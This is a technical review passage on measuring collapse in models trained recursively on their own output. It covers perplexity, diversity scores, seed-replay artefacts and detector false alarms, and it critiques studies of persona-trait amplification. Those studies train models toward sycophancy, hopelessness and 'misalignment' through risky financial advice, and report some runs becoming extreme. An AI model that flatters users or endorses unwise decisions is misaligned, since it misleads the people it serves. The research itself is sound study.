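Shumailov and colleagues used both kinds of perplexity in their language-model experiment. Fine-tuning OPT-125m on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on that collection from 115 to an average of 34. They then cut the original training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on these continuations. They ran the whole chain of models five times with different random seeds. Because every generation's prompts came from the original articles, a model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles exactly.

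In one version, the models trained for five epochs (passes through the data), with no original data kept after the start. The paper describes the performance loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Perplexity may have risen from 20 to 28, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 34, or by 20 to 28 points, to roughly 54–62. Either way, the later models still predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

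The other version kept 10% of the original data in each generation. It degraded less, but that data may not be the only reason, because its models also trained for ten epochs instead of five. Srivastava found a similar benefit in GPT-2 models trained on text sampled at a top-p of 0.95. After nine generations, perplexity on human text had risen from 50 to 437 without human text in the training data and to 82 with 10% human text, although the mixed runs also took more training steps.

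Shumailov and colleagues then used generation 0 to score the sequences that each generation wrote, and plotted the results as histograms. Over the generations, the sequences became more concentrated where generation 0 assigned high probability, while a tail of sequences with very low probability also grew. The concentration would probably have been weaker with ordinary sampling instead of beam search.

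An average can hide both changes. Suppose ten texts each have a perplexity of 30. Later, nine have a perplexity of 15 and one has a perplexity of 165. The mean is still 30, but the median has halved. If the texts are equally long, the perplexity of all their tokens together is now about 19, because that calculation averages the logs of the perplexities. A study that reports only one of these figures could therefore find either no change or a large fall in the same data.

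The paper's sample outputs suggest what kind of text the histograms cover. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, generation 0 continues with a muddled but relevant passage about architecture. Generation 5 lists more than 20 languages, and generation 9 lists jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. A list of jackrabbits is unlikely to follow a passage about churches, but once the list has started, each new entry is easy to predict.

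### Why repetition scores well

Suppose a model writes the same four-token phrase ten times. The first time, the reference model gives each token a probability of 1%. After that, the phrase is already in its context, and it gives each token a probability of 90%. The phrase has a perplexity of 100 on its own, but the whole text has a perplexity of 1.7. Repetitive text can therefore have a lower perplexity than good prose.

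Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated tokens during generation to check whether repetition explained their results. The penalty pushed the models towards less likely continuations, and perplexity rose to about twice that of the original experiment. Repetition is therefore not the only cause of the damage, but the penalty also distorted the training text.

Roe and colleagues suggest a different remedy in their work on persona traits. They calculate perplexity over a short block of text, from token a up to but not including token b, and hide everything before the block:

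block perplexity = exp(−(1/(b − a)) × Σ ln p(xₜ | xₐ … xₜ₋₁)), for t from a to b − 1

In the example above, if each block held exactly one phrase, its perplexity would be about 100, because the scoring model's context would never include an earlier copy of the phrase.

Block perplexity only works if the repeated unit is longer than the block. If a block contains 20 identical emojis, and the model gives the first a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the rest 90%, the block's perplexity is 1.6, even when the model can't see the text before it. Roe and colleagues show outputs like this, and the worst consist almost entirely of repeated emojis. They also track the share of characters that are emojis, which detects this directly.

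Hiding the context also has a drawback. A block that starts mid-sentence is harder to predict, even in good writing, and a sensible reply can look surprising without the question it answers. Block perplexities are therefore comparable only if the blocks have the same length.

A model can also score its own output. Roe and colleagues sample five answers to each prompt, average the negative log probability per token that the model assigns to them, and take the exponential. They call the result the branching factor, a measure Yang and colleagues introduced. It estimates how many plausible next tokens the model has as it writes. It measures the model's own uncertainty rather than its resemblance to another model or to human text.

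### Two hard cases for diversity scores

Srivastava's temperature experiments can be used to test whether word-level diversity and human-text perplexity agree. The fixed human text was Jane Austen's novel *Persuasion*, which was not in the training data. The table compares generation 9 with generation 0 for six combinations of sampling settings. Collision entropy rises when two randomly chosen words are less likely to match. The last column shows the final human-text perplexity divided by its starting value.

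| Training top-p | Training temperature | Change in collision entropy (bits) | Human-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.00 | −1.49 | 11.6× |
| 0.60 | 1.18 | −1.26 | 37.3× |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | −1.22 | 22.4× |
| 0.80 | 1.09 | −0.76 | 19.2× |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.89 | 7.8× |
| 1.00 | 1.10 | +4.87 | 8.1× |

With a top-p of 0.60, raising the temperature from 1.00 to 1.18 brought collision entropy closer to its starting value but more than tripled human-text perplexity, both in all five seeds. Someone who monitored only collision entropy would therefore conclude that the higher temperature had partly protected the model. At the higher temperature, the geometric mean probability that the model gave the actual next token was only 1/37 of generation 0's. Both sets of models had lost about 95% of their word types, so the higher temperature had probably just evened out the use of the few remaining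 words.

With a top-p of 0.80, a smaller rise in temperature also moved collision entropy towards its starting value, but this time human-text perplexity improved in four of the five seeds. A diversity score can therefore change in the same way whether the model gets better or worse.

Human-text perplexity is also limited, because it shows how badly a model fits human text but not whether the model's own writing has become too narrow or too random. In the last two rows, training temperatures of 0.90 and 1.10 did about the same damage by this measure, yet the models lost most of their word types at 0.90 and gained many new ones at 1.10.

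In the second hard case, models became much more certain about human text while becoming much worse at predicting it. Srivastava trained GPT-2 over nine generations on text sampled with a top-p of 0.80. The model's uncertainty about the next token in human text fell from the equivalent of about 26 equally likely tokens to 2.4, while its perplexity on human text rose from 50.3 to 2,189.

These results are compatible because the first number depends only on the model's probabilities, while the second also depends on what the human author wrote. After "She opened the", a model might give "door" a probability of 95% and "letter" a probability of 0.01%. If the author wrote "letter", the model is both confident and badly wrong.

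If the model's probabilities matched human writing, the two numbers would be about the same. (They would differ slightly here, because Srivastava discarded the least likely 5% of probability when calculating uncertainty but not perplexity.) The ratio between them is therefore a rough measure of overconfidence, and it rose from about 2 to about 900. Falling uncertainty alone can't show overconfidence, since a model that had learned to predict people better would also become more certain.

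### Training on answers from several models

Most of the recursive experiments train a model on text from a single source, usually its direct predecessor. Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether mixing sources reduces the damage, though over only one round of fine-tuning. They started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with human-written answers, and created two kinds of synthetic version, one with every answer written by a Llama model and one with the answers divided among Llama and three models from other developers. They did this with small, medium and large source models, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on the results.

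The synthetic answers were about three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more with each other. On a scale where 100 means no overlap (100 minus self-BLEU), human answers scored 89 and synthetic ones 80. Some of this gap may come from length, because a phrase is more likely to appear in another answer when the answers are longer. Semantic diversity was nearly the same, at 0.97 for human answers and 0.95 for synthetic ones.

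The table shows the average perplexity of each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions, as scored by the original Llama model of the same size. The averages exclude outliers.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Small Llama | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Four small models | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Medium Llama | – | 1.15 |
| Four medium models | – | 1.26 |
| Large Llama | – | 1.17 |
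| Four large models | – | 1.42 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Mixed data led to higher perplexity than Llama data in every comparison between sources of the same size. Schaffelder and Gatt take this as evidence that diverse sources can reduce the narrowing of a model's output.

I doubt this conclusion follows from the table alone.

The original Llama scores the text, so perplexity rises whenever the answers become less like Llama's, whether or not they become more varied. For example, the 70B model's answers scored 1.27 after it trained on the small Llama's answers alone and 1.26 after it trained on answers from four medium models, so a single unfamiliar source raised perplexity about as much as four did. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of source diversity from the other effects of mixing sources. Training on answers from one non-Llama model at a time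 would help separate them.

The results on human text are stronger evidence. Both Llama models predicted unseen human answers better after training on mixed data than they did before fine-tuning or after training on Llama data. Mixed data also helped preserve the variety of wording in the models' answers, while semantic diversity changed less. This is encouraging, but it's unclear from a single round whether the benefit would last if four models kept training on one another's output.

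### MAUVE

Human-text perplexity mainly penalises a model for missing things that people write, and reference-model perplexity can reveal text that the reference model would not expect. MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines both kinds of error in one score. It works in four steps:

1. A language model converts samples of human and generated text into vectors.
2. An algorithm groups similar vectors into clusters.
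3. The program calculates what share of the human texts and what share of the generated texts fall into each cluster.
4. It compares these two lists of shares with various mixtures of the two, and summarises the differences as a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the shares are identical.

The score falls if the model underuses a cluster that is common in human texts or overuses one that is rare. It doesn't measure variety within a cluster. If a fifth of human texts are ghost stories and a fifth of the model's texts are copies of one ghost story, the ghost story cluster doesn't lower the score.

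MAUVE showed damage that several diversity scores missed in one of Srivastava's experiments. After nine generations of training on untruncated samples at temperature 1, collision entropy had risen, distinct-2 had barely changed and self-BLEU had fallen slightly, none of which suggests a loss of diversity. But MAUVE had fallen from 0.64 to 0.46, and with a top-p of 0.80 it fell to 0.10.

In the main temperature experiment, which started from a different version of GPT-2, MAUVE fell from 0.71 to 0.08 with the same untruncated sampling. Comparing this with the fall to 0.46 would be unwise because the score depends on which model produces the vectors and how long the passages are. Srivastava reports that these details were not fully recorded for the main experiment.

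### Which human text?

Any comparison with human writing depends on which human writing is chosen. *Dreams are more “predictable” than you think* compared the perplexity of Wikipedia articles and dream reports. Wikipedia had lower perplexity under every version of GPT-2 and OLMo tested, and for GPT-2 the gap grew with model size. People wrote both sets of texts, so higher perplexity doesn't mean that a text is less human.

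Dividing each generation's perplexity by generation 0's on the same text removes this difference in difficulty, but the ratio still varies between texts. Srivastava rescored the final models on three more books. For GPT-2 trained on untruncated samples at a temperature of 1, final perplexity was 3.8 times generation 0's on *Persuasion*, 3.4 times on *Sense and Sensibility*, and 4.5 times on both *Moby Dick* and the children's book *The Adventures of Buster Bear*. The training data included another Austen novel, *Emma*, which may be why perplexity rose least on the two Austen novels.

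When the damage is milder, the choice of book can change whether a model counts as degraded. Srivastava's criterion was that perplexity on human text had at least doubled. Of 15 models based on Pythia-160m, 12 met this threshold on *Persuasion*, 11 on *Sense and Sensibility*, and all 15 on each of the other two books.

The reference text can also make a remedy look better than it is. Srivastava added human text to the training data partway through a recursive run, so that it made up about a quarter of the total, and compared the result with an otherwise identical run without it. The test text was the first half of a novel. Adding the second half of that novel at generation 8 made the final perplexity 97% lower than in the comparison run, while adding text from the King James Bible made it 81% lower. At generation 1, adding text from the novel lowered the final perplexity by 27%, but adding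 text from the Bible raised it by 15%.

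## What makes two generations comparable

A diversity score depends on the random draws, the sample length and the sampler's settings, as well as the choice of human text. If any of the sampling conditions differ between two generations, the score can change even if training hasn't changed the model. Sampling can also change the model itself, because the next generation learns the sampler's quirks from its training text.

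### One seed for every request

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiment. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that one common way of fixing it can make a model's output collapse within three generations.

The loop ran on eight base models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continued 4,200 short openings of Wikipedia paragraphs at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95. A filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The diversity measure was distinct-4, the share of four-word sequences that are unique, computed over the first 800 continuations.

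The text was generated with vLLM, a program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number from an exponential distribution for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number. This method chooses each token with exactly its own probability. But if a user gives vLLM a single seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same step. A token with a very small number at step 14 is then likely to be chosen at step 14 in many unrelated texts. In one untrained model's batch, "in" appeared at that step in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about 5 expected from its frequency at other steps.

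If a token has probability p in every text and its shared random number is x, it wins in about this share of the texts:

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose p is 5% and x is 0.051, a value that only one draw in 20 falls below. The token then wins in 38% of the texts instead of 5%. Other seeds would give different percentages, but the average over all seeds is still 5%.

Using the same seed in the next generation causes a problem because training has made the winning token more probable, and the same small number then favours it again. In this simplified model, if training moves p a fifth of the way towards the token's share of the training text, the shares in generations 0 to 3 are 38%, 68%, 84% and 91%.

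Liu and Han tested the two conditions separately on two of the models. The table gives distinct-4 at generations 0 and 3.

| Seed | Shared by all requests | Same in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed, replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.983 → 0.051 |
| One new seed per generation | Yes | No | 0.981 → 0.955 | 0.983 → 0.981 |
| One per request, replayed | No | Yes | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |
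| One per request, always new | No | No | 0.999 → 0.999 | 0.999 → 1.000 |

Only the combination of sharing a seed and replaying it caused the fast collapse. In seven of the eight models, distinct-4 fell to between 0.045 and 0.38 by generation 3 with a replayed shared seed, but was at least 0.98 in that generation with separate seeds.

Using a new shared seed in each generation is still not entirely safe. In a longer run of StableLM-3B, the phrase "British Army Chief General" first appeared in generation 4 and had spread to 15% of the texts by generation 8.

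The phrases that spread through the output have little to do with the training data. In StableLM-2-1.6B, "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 texts at generation 0, then in 16, 577 and finally all 800. The phrase wasn't in any of the prompts, and the untrained model didn't write it when each request had its own seed.

By generation 3, the model had also learned the phrase. When Liu and Han used separate seeds to generate text from that model, distinct-4 recovered from 0.15 to 0.82, but the phrase still appeared in 46% of the texts. A model that had used separate seeds throughout scored 0.998 and never produced the phrase. Changing the sampling procedure therefore removed about four-fifths of the measured loss, and the rest came from what the model had learned. This test covered only one model and one starting seed.

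The same process could affect a persona trait. If sampling had happened to produce an effusive compliment instead of a string of nouns, a sycophancy score would probably have risen only because of the choice of seed.

### How much replay explains

Replay can't explain the repeated phrases that Shumailov and colleagues reported, because they used beam search, which doesn't involve random draws. It can't explain Srivastava's results either, since those runs used new random numbers in each generation. At a temperature of 0.7, replay made almost no difference. Distinct-4 in StableLM-2-1.6B fell slowly to about 0.92 over six generations with separate seeds, and ended within 0.02 of that value with a replayed seed.

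Liu and Han found a related problem in a peer-reviewed experiment by Kazdan and co-workers, who fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The sampling script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requested 64 texts from each, all with the same seed. When Liu and Han ran the same kind of request on a small stand-in model, only 64 of the 4,096 texts were distinct. In the experiment's released data for one training round, only 907 of 12,531 texts were distinct, and three quarters of the rows contained texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times.

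Duplicates like these reduce the effective sample size, and the resampling theory predicts that smaller samples lose variety faster. Liu and Han don't claim that this changed the experiment's conclusions, and some of the duplicates don't fit the pattern that a shared seed would produce.

Three of the eight models became incoherent even with separate seeds. The table compares their texts at generations 0 and 3. Perplexity is computed with a fixed model, GPT-2-large. A symbol run is six or more consecutive characters that are not letters, digits or spaces.

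| Model | Distinct-4 | Perplexity | Texts with a symbol run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.998 → 0.996 | 104 → 319 | 1% → 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.961 → 0.981 | 125 → 325 | 4% → 37% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.933 → 0.992 | 85 → 300 | 2% → 19% |

Distinct-4 stayed high in all three models and rose in the two Qwen models, whose texts were turning into lists of words and switching between languages. Perplexity detected the change, but not reliably from one generation to the next. Granite's perplexity rose to 669 in generation 2, when the text was a jumble of words, then fell to 319 as the text became loops of brackets and punctuation. Someone who compared only those two generations might have concluded that the model was recovering.

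### The length of the sample

In Srivastava's untruncated runs at a temperature of 1, the measured loss of word types depended on sample length. Counting only the first 13,000 words reduced the loss from 43% to 24%. In samples of 1,000 words or fewer, the number of word types rose in all five seeds.

As with the type-token ratio in short windows, a short sample says more about common words than about the size of the vocabulary. Since N independent draws miss a word of probability q with probability (1 − q)^N, the expected number of types is

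expected types = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N]

Suppose "the" makes up 30% of an early model's text and 2,000 other words share the rest equally. In a later model's text, "the" makes up only 10% and 1,200 other words share the rest equally. A 100-word sample contains about 70 distinct words from the early model and 88 from the later one, because the later model repeats "the" less often. A 10,000-word sample contains about 1,940 and 1,200. The number of distinct words therefore rises by about 26% or falls by about 38% between the two models, depending on the sample size.

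Collision entropy is much less sensitive to text length than the number of word types is. When Srivastava drew 13,000 words at random from the word frequencies of a generation 0 text, the sample contained only about 31% of the text's word types, but its collision entropy was just 0.013 bits lower than the full text's.

### Settings that come with the model

Developers often release a model with a file of default sampling settings, which apply unless the experimenter overrides them. For Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, this file includes a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens already in the context less likely. Srivastava set the temperature and top-p explicitly but left the penalty in place. Collision entropy rose when this model trained on truncated text, but fell in all nine other combinations of model, language and training method.

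Srivastava then repeated the runs without the penalty. The table shows the changes over nine generations and gives the final human-text perplexity as a multiple of its starting value.

| Training top-p | Repetition penalty | Word types | Collision entropy (bits) | Human-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.1 | −59% | +0.47 | 21.8× |
| 0.80 | None | −86% | −1.18 | 10.8× |
| 1.00 | 1.1 | +36% | +2.35 | 3.4× |
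| 1.00 | None | −26% | +0.02 | 1.5× |

Removing the penalty restored the usual fall in entropy. The penalty had made the diversity scores look better, but the models trained with it were about twice as bad at predicting human text. The penalty applied to both the training text and the measurement text, so the rerun doesn't show how much each contributed to the rise in entropy.

The penalty also raised the collision entropy of generation 0 from 6.57 to 7.62 bits. If an experimenter had measured generation 0 without the penalty and a later generation with it, entropy would have appeared to rise by about one bit even if training had changed nothing.

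Even an ordinary choice of sampler can reverse the direction of a small measured change. Srivastava generated new text from the GPT-2 models that had trained at a temperature of 1. Compared with generation 0, the text's Shannon entropy was 0.13 bits lower when sampled with a top-p of 1, but 0.22 bits higher with a top-p of 0.9. The loss of word types and the rise in min-entropy appeared in every seed with both samplers.

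### False alarms

Using a diversity measure as a warning requires deciding how large a change should trigger the warning. Srivastava tested three rules based on richness and min-entropy. The table shows how many runs each rule flagged. "Degraded" means that perplexity on human text had at least doubled.

| Rule | Degraded (95 runs) | Untrained (6 runs) | Trained on human text (3 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
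| Either measure changes by more than 1 bit | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| As above, or they move in opposite directions by more than 0.2 bits each | 95 | 0 | 3 |
| As above, without the 0.2-bit minimum | 95 | 6 | 3 |

The second rule caught every degraded run, but it also flagged all three models trained on human text, even though their perplexity on other human text had fallen by 40%. Without the minimum, the rule flagged models that hadn't changed, because two samples from the same model always differ slightly.

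The one-bit rule had no false alarms here, but only nine runs could have produced one, and six of those involved no training. One-bit rules did much worse in a small test with Pythia-160m, misclassifying five or six of the 12 runs. Six of the 12 were healthy runs, in which human text made up at least half of the training data.

In the main GPT-2 experiment, the second rule typically gave its warning one generation before perplexity doubled. But all 75 runs eventually degraded, so a rule that always gave a warning would have been right every time.

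Any detector can catch more collapses by raising more alarms, so a fair comparison holds the false-alarm rate fixed. In *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control*, Mullett (2026) accepted a detector only if it flagged 3% to 7% of the control cases. Mullett used data from stock-market crashes and simulated film recommendations for the test. Mullett's own detector was designed to detect growing disturbances, persistent feedback and falling diversity.

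No detector passed. At its planned setting, Mullett's detector never gave an alarm, even though the film data included 35,584 collapses. The closest of the 105 other settings tried on that data flagged 1.4% of the controls and 11% of the collapses. That setting failed because its false alarm rate was below the required range, which a slightly more sensitive setting might have reached. The market data had only 38 controls, so a detector could pass only by flagging exactly two of them. The benchmark therefore provides little support for the detectors, but it doesn't show that early warning is impossible.

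Mullett's paper also provides almost no evidence about language models. For its language-model analysis, Mullett read perplexity values off Shumailov and colleagues' published graphs and didn't run a false-alarm test. Mullett measured "diversity" as the inverse of how much perplexity differed between the five runs, so runs that drift apart count as a loss of diversity whether or not the text becomes less varied. Mullett presents the analysis only as a check that the data move in the expected direction.

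### Controls for a fair comparison

The following controls would rule out most of these alternative explanations:

- Use the same prompts and sampler for every generation, and set every sampling option explicitly, including penalties. The measured text should be separate from the training text, so that a quirk of the training sampler doesn't also affect the measurement.
- Give each request its own seed. A quick check before training is to count texts that open with the same three words as another. In five of Liu and Han's models, the figure was 6–9% with a shared seed and at most 0.3% with separate seeds.
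- State the length in words and cut every generation's text to it. An equal number of answers isn't enough, because the average length can change. In one StableLM-2-1.6B run, it grew from 89 to 111 words over eight generations.
- Repeat the training with several seeds. Five runs of Pythia-160m with identical settings ended with perplexities of 1.84 to 2.09 times their starting value, so Srivastava's threshold of 2 classed three as healthy and two as degraded.
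- Include an untrained control by sampling generation 0 more than once. In Srivastava's 13,000-word samples, chance alone changed richness, Shannon entropy and collision entropy by up to 0.15 bits and min-entropy by up to 0.24.
- Include a human-data control that trains on the same amount of human text for the same number of steps. If a measure changes just as much in this control, the change isn't specific to training on model-written text.

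## Measuring the strength of a persona trait across generations

Trait scores need the same controls as diversity scores. They also need a definition of what it means for a model to have more of a trait, because very different behaviour can produce the same average score.

### Frequency, strength and breadth

A trait can appear in more of a model's answers, more intensely, or in more kinds of conversation. Suppose a judge scores answers to 12 questions for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 100, and we count answers above 50 as sycophantic.

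- Model A scores 30 on every answer.
- Model B scores 90 on a third of its answers to each question and 0 on the rest.
- Model C scores 90 on every answer to four of the questions and 0 on every answer to the other eight.

All three models average 30, but A never gives a sycophantic answer, B flatters everyone some of the time, and C always flatters people who ask about certain subjects. If a later generation of C averaged 60, it might have started flattering on eight questions instead of four, with its flattering answers no more extreme than before.

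Breadth also depends on which questions the researcher asks. Roe and colleagues used 12 questions per trait, and nearly all their sycophancy questions invite the model to approve of something unwise, such as driving without insurance or replacing surgery with essential oils. Their score therefore measures endorsement of bad decisions more than flattery in ordinary conversation.

### Judges, forced choices and activations

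The most common way to score a trait is to have another language model rate it. Roe and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate each answer from 1 to 100, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If the judge gives 75 a probability of 40%, 80 a probability of 30% and 70 a probability of 20%, the weighted average is 75.6. This score is steadier than a single sampled rating, but it hides how widely the probabilities are spread. A judge that gives 10 and 90 equal probability produces the same score as one that puts all its probability on 50.

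A trait's name can also fail to match what the judge scores. Roe and colleagues' "NVIDIA bear" trait is pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, but the test questions are about things like road trips and houseplants, and the judge rates how cautious the answers are.

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how precise judge scores are. The researchers built a controller that adjusts a model's internal state to produce a requested average trait score, and calibrated it on ten questions per trait. When they requested sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 from Qwen3-8B, its answers to ten new questions averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was about 5 to 6 points, even though each score averaged 100 answers. Scores from different sets of questions can therefore differ by several points even if the model hasn't changed.

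A different approach is to make the model choose between traits. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, call the results revealed preferences. They drew random pairs from a list of about 150 one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one of the two without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user message, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 of these judgments, they calculated Elo ratings, which chess uses to rank players by their game results. Under the standard Elo formula, a trait rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of the pairings between them.

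This method covers far more traits than a single-trait rating, and it doesn't rely on models' descriptions of themselves, which match people's impressions only weakly. But the ratings are relative, so sycophancy can rise in the ranking because the model has become less willing to adopt other traits. If every trait became stronger at once, the ratings might not change. The method also measures only which trait a model picks when offered a choice, so a model could rarely pick "sycophantic" and still flatter people when it isn't asked to choose.

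Maiya and colleagues used the method before and after training three models to adopt 11 personas. After training, the ratings were much more spread out, which means that the models had stronger preferences. The models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87. This similarity is unsurprising, since all three had trained on the same character descriptions.

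Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure a trait inside the model. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one of its layers as it processes text. The researcher averages the activations when the model has instructions to show a trait, averages them again when it has instructions to do the opposite, and subtracts the second average from the first. This gives a direction v, and the score for a new activation h is its projection, or how far it lies along that direction:

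projection = (h · v) / |v|

This measurement takes little compute and could detect a change before it is obvious in the text. However, its units don't correspond to fixed amounts of behaviour change. Jin and colleagues point out that pushing a model equally far along two trait directions can change its behaviour by different amounts. When they steered Qwen3-8B this way while keeping its average coherence score at 75 or above, its sycophancy score reached 89.9 but its "evil" score reached only 3.3.

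Recursive training adds another problem because it changes the weights that produce the activations, so a direction found in generation 0 might not correspond to the same behaviour in generation 5. Jin and colleagues recalibrated their controller whenever they updated it. A researcher who tracks projections across generations would similarly need to check them against judged answers.

### How Roe and colleagues tested for amplification

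Besides sycophancy, NVIDIA bear and the mystical "bliss", Roe and colleagues studied hopelessness, misanthropy, misalignment and "lucky", a superstitious optimism. For each trait, they first fine-tuned a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of model-written examples, using risky financial advice for misalignment. This produced the seed model (unrelated to random seeds). They then ran the recursive loop from it and scored each generation's answers separately for the trait and for coherence.

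A run counted as amplifying if its trait score was at least 15 points above the seed model's at cycle 4 or later. The threshold was set at 15 points to stay above the ordinary variation between runs. Under this rule, a seed model that already scores above 85 can't count as amplifying, however extreme its answers become. Also, because one high cycle is enough, longer runs have more chances to meet the threshold by luck.

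The experiments covered three kinds of training: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on chat answers, SFT on free-form documents, and direct preference optimization (DPO). Only the bliss and misalignment traits have reported results for all three.

| Training method | Traits with reported results | Restarted from the initial model | Weights kept between cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | All except misanthropy | Mostly stable or falling, with rare rises | Similar pattern for hopelessness |
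| Documents | Bliss, misalignment, NVIDIA bear | 12 of 270 runs amplified | No clear amplification |
| DPO | Bliss, lucky, misalignment, misanthropy | Mostly no rise | Reliable rise for lucky and bliss, moderate for misanthropy, minimal for misalignment |

### Supervised fine-tuning and documents

Small changes in the amount of data had a large effect on the SFT results. With 24 seed examples and either 30 or 40 generated examples per cycle, the lucky score rose in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With 26 seed examples, it fell almost to zero by cycle 6. Larger datasets made the trait more stable but not stronger. With 250 or 1,000 generated examples per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles.

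Hopelessness and sycophancy increased more. Hopelessness scores started at about 2 in the original Qwen model and 4.5 in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and rose to between 83 and 99 in some runs. In runs with a couple more or fewer seed examples, they fell back to the original level.

In the document experiments, five of the 12 amplifying runs were for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. For Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment amplified with 30 generated documents per cycle but stayed level or fell with 50. Roe and colleagues conclude that accidental amplification is unlikely with these methods. That seems a fair reading of their results, although 30 documents is far less data than models see when pre-training on the web.

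The kind of prompt probably matters too. Maiya and colleagues report that one round of supervised training on a model's own writing strengthened its new character. They produced the 12,000 training transcripts by asking the model to reflect on its character and to talk to another copy of itself, so much of the text was about the trait. Roe and colleagues mostly asked their model for practical advice, which gives a trait fewer chances to appear.

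### Why DPO behaves differently

The DPO experiments started with 100 preference pairs, then used 40 to 160 pairs per cycle. In the continuing runs, the lucky score rose at every dataset size of 80 or more pairs. Some runs eventually reached an extreme version of the trait.

The loss function helps to explain why continuing differs from restarting. For each pair of answers, DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − ln(p(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))])

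Here p is the probability that the current model gives an answer, p_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives the same answer, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the loss by increasing the expression in brackets.

Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each cycle as the reference. The trained model and the reference are identical at that point, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, however strongly the model already prefers the chosen answers. In a continuing run, each cycle therefore starts where the last one ended and again pushes the model toward the chosen answers. The β penalty limits how far the model moves in one cycle but not how far it moves in total. In a restarted run, the reference is always the initial model, and the model has only one cycle to move away from it.

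Roe and colleagues also tried taking the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of from the initial model. The lucky score still rose reliably. They explain that DPO strengthens a trait whenever the chosen answers show more of it than the rejected ones, even if the difference is too small for the judge to detect. This fits the early cycles, when the scores were close to the initial model's.

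Keeping the weights between generations was not enough to cause amplification. Roe and colleagues found no clear amplification when they trained a single Qwen3-4B-Instruct model repeatedly on its own documents without restarting. In the hopelessness SFT runs, keeping the weights changed which runs amplified but not the overall pattern. The risk therefore seems to come from combining continued weights with DPO's rejected answers, which push the model away from a model with less of the trait. The evidence supports limiting continual DPO, as Roe and colleagues recommend, more clearly than limiting all continual training.

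However, the comparison between methods isn't entirely even. The DPO seed cycle barely raised the trait score, so those runs had plenty of room to rise. For the SFT runs, Roe and colleagues chose the number of seed examples to produce several starting scores, up to about 80, and a model that starts at 80 can gain at most 20 points. They also did not test sycophancy with DPO, even though they call it a natural candidate for amplification because users may prefer agreeable answers.

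### Repeating the runs that amplified

To test whether the SFT results were reproducible, Roe and colleagues repeated several amplifying setups with new random seeds. In half the repeats, they kept the original seed model and redid only the later cycles, and in the other half they also retrained the seed model. In one lucky setup, none of the ten repeats with the original seed model amplified. In one sycophancy setup, five of ten did. The table gives the totals for all setups.

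| Trait | Original seed model | Retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, weights kept | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss, constant learning rate | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Bliss, falling learning rate | 0 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Total | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

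With the original seed models, 25% of repeats amplified overall, mostly due to hopelessness. Without that trait, only 7 of 110 repeats (about 6%) amplified. Roe and colleagues repeated these setups because they had amplified the first time, and some had probably done so by luck, so some decline was to be expected.

The right-hand column is weaker evidence that amplification is fragile than it looks, because much of the fragility comes from training the trait into the seed model. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples raised the seed model's score from around 5% to around 40%. Because the score is so sensitive to the number of examples, a retrained seed model often didn't acquire the trait at all, as Roe and colleagues acknowledge. Those repeats had nothing to amplify, so they provide little evidence about what would happen to a model that already had the trait.

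### Stronger traits and less coherent text

Amplification often damaged the text. In one SFT run that amplified luckiness, the judge gave the final model nearly the maximum trait score, but its answers were mostly repeated emojis associated with luck. Llama, when amplified for hopelessness, repeated "I'm sorry" in loops, and Qwen sometimes repeated the user's prompt word for word. Judged by trait score alone, these models would look like extreme versions of a persona, even though they had largely stopped answering the question.

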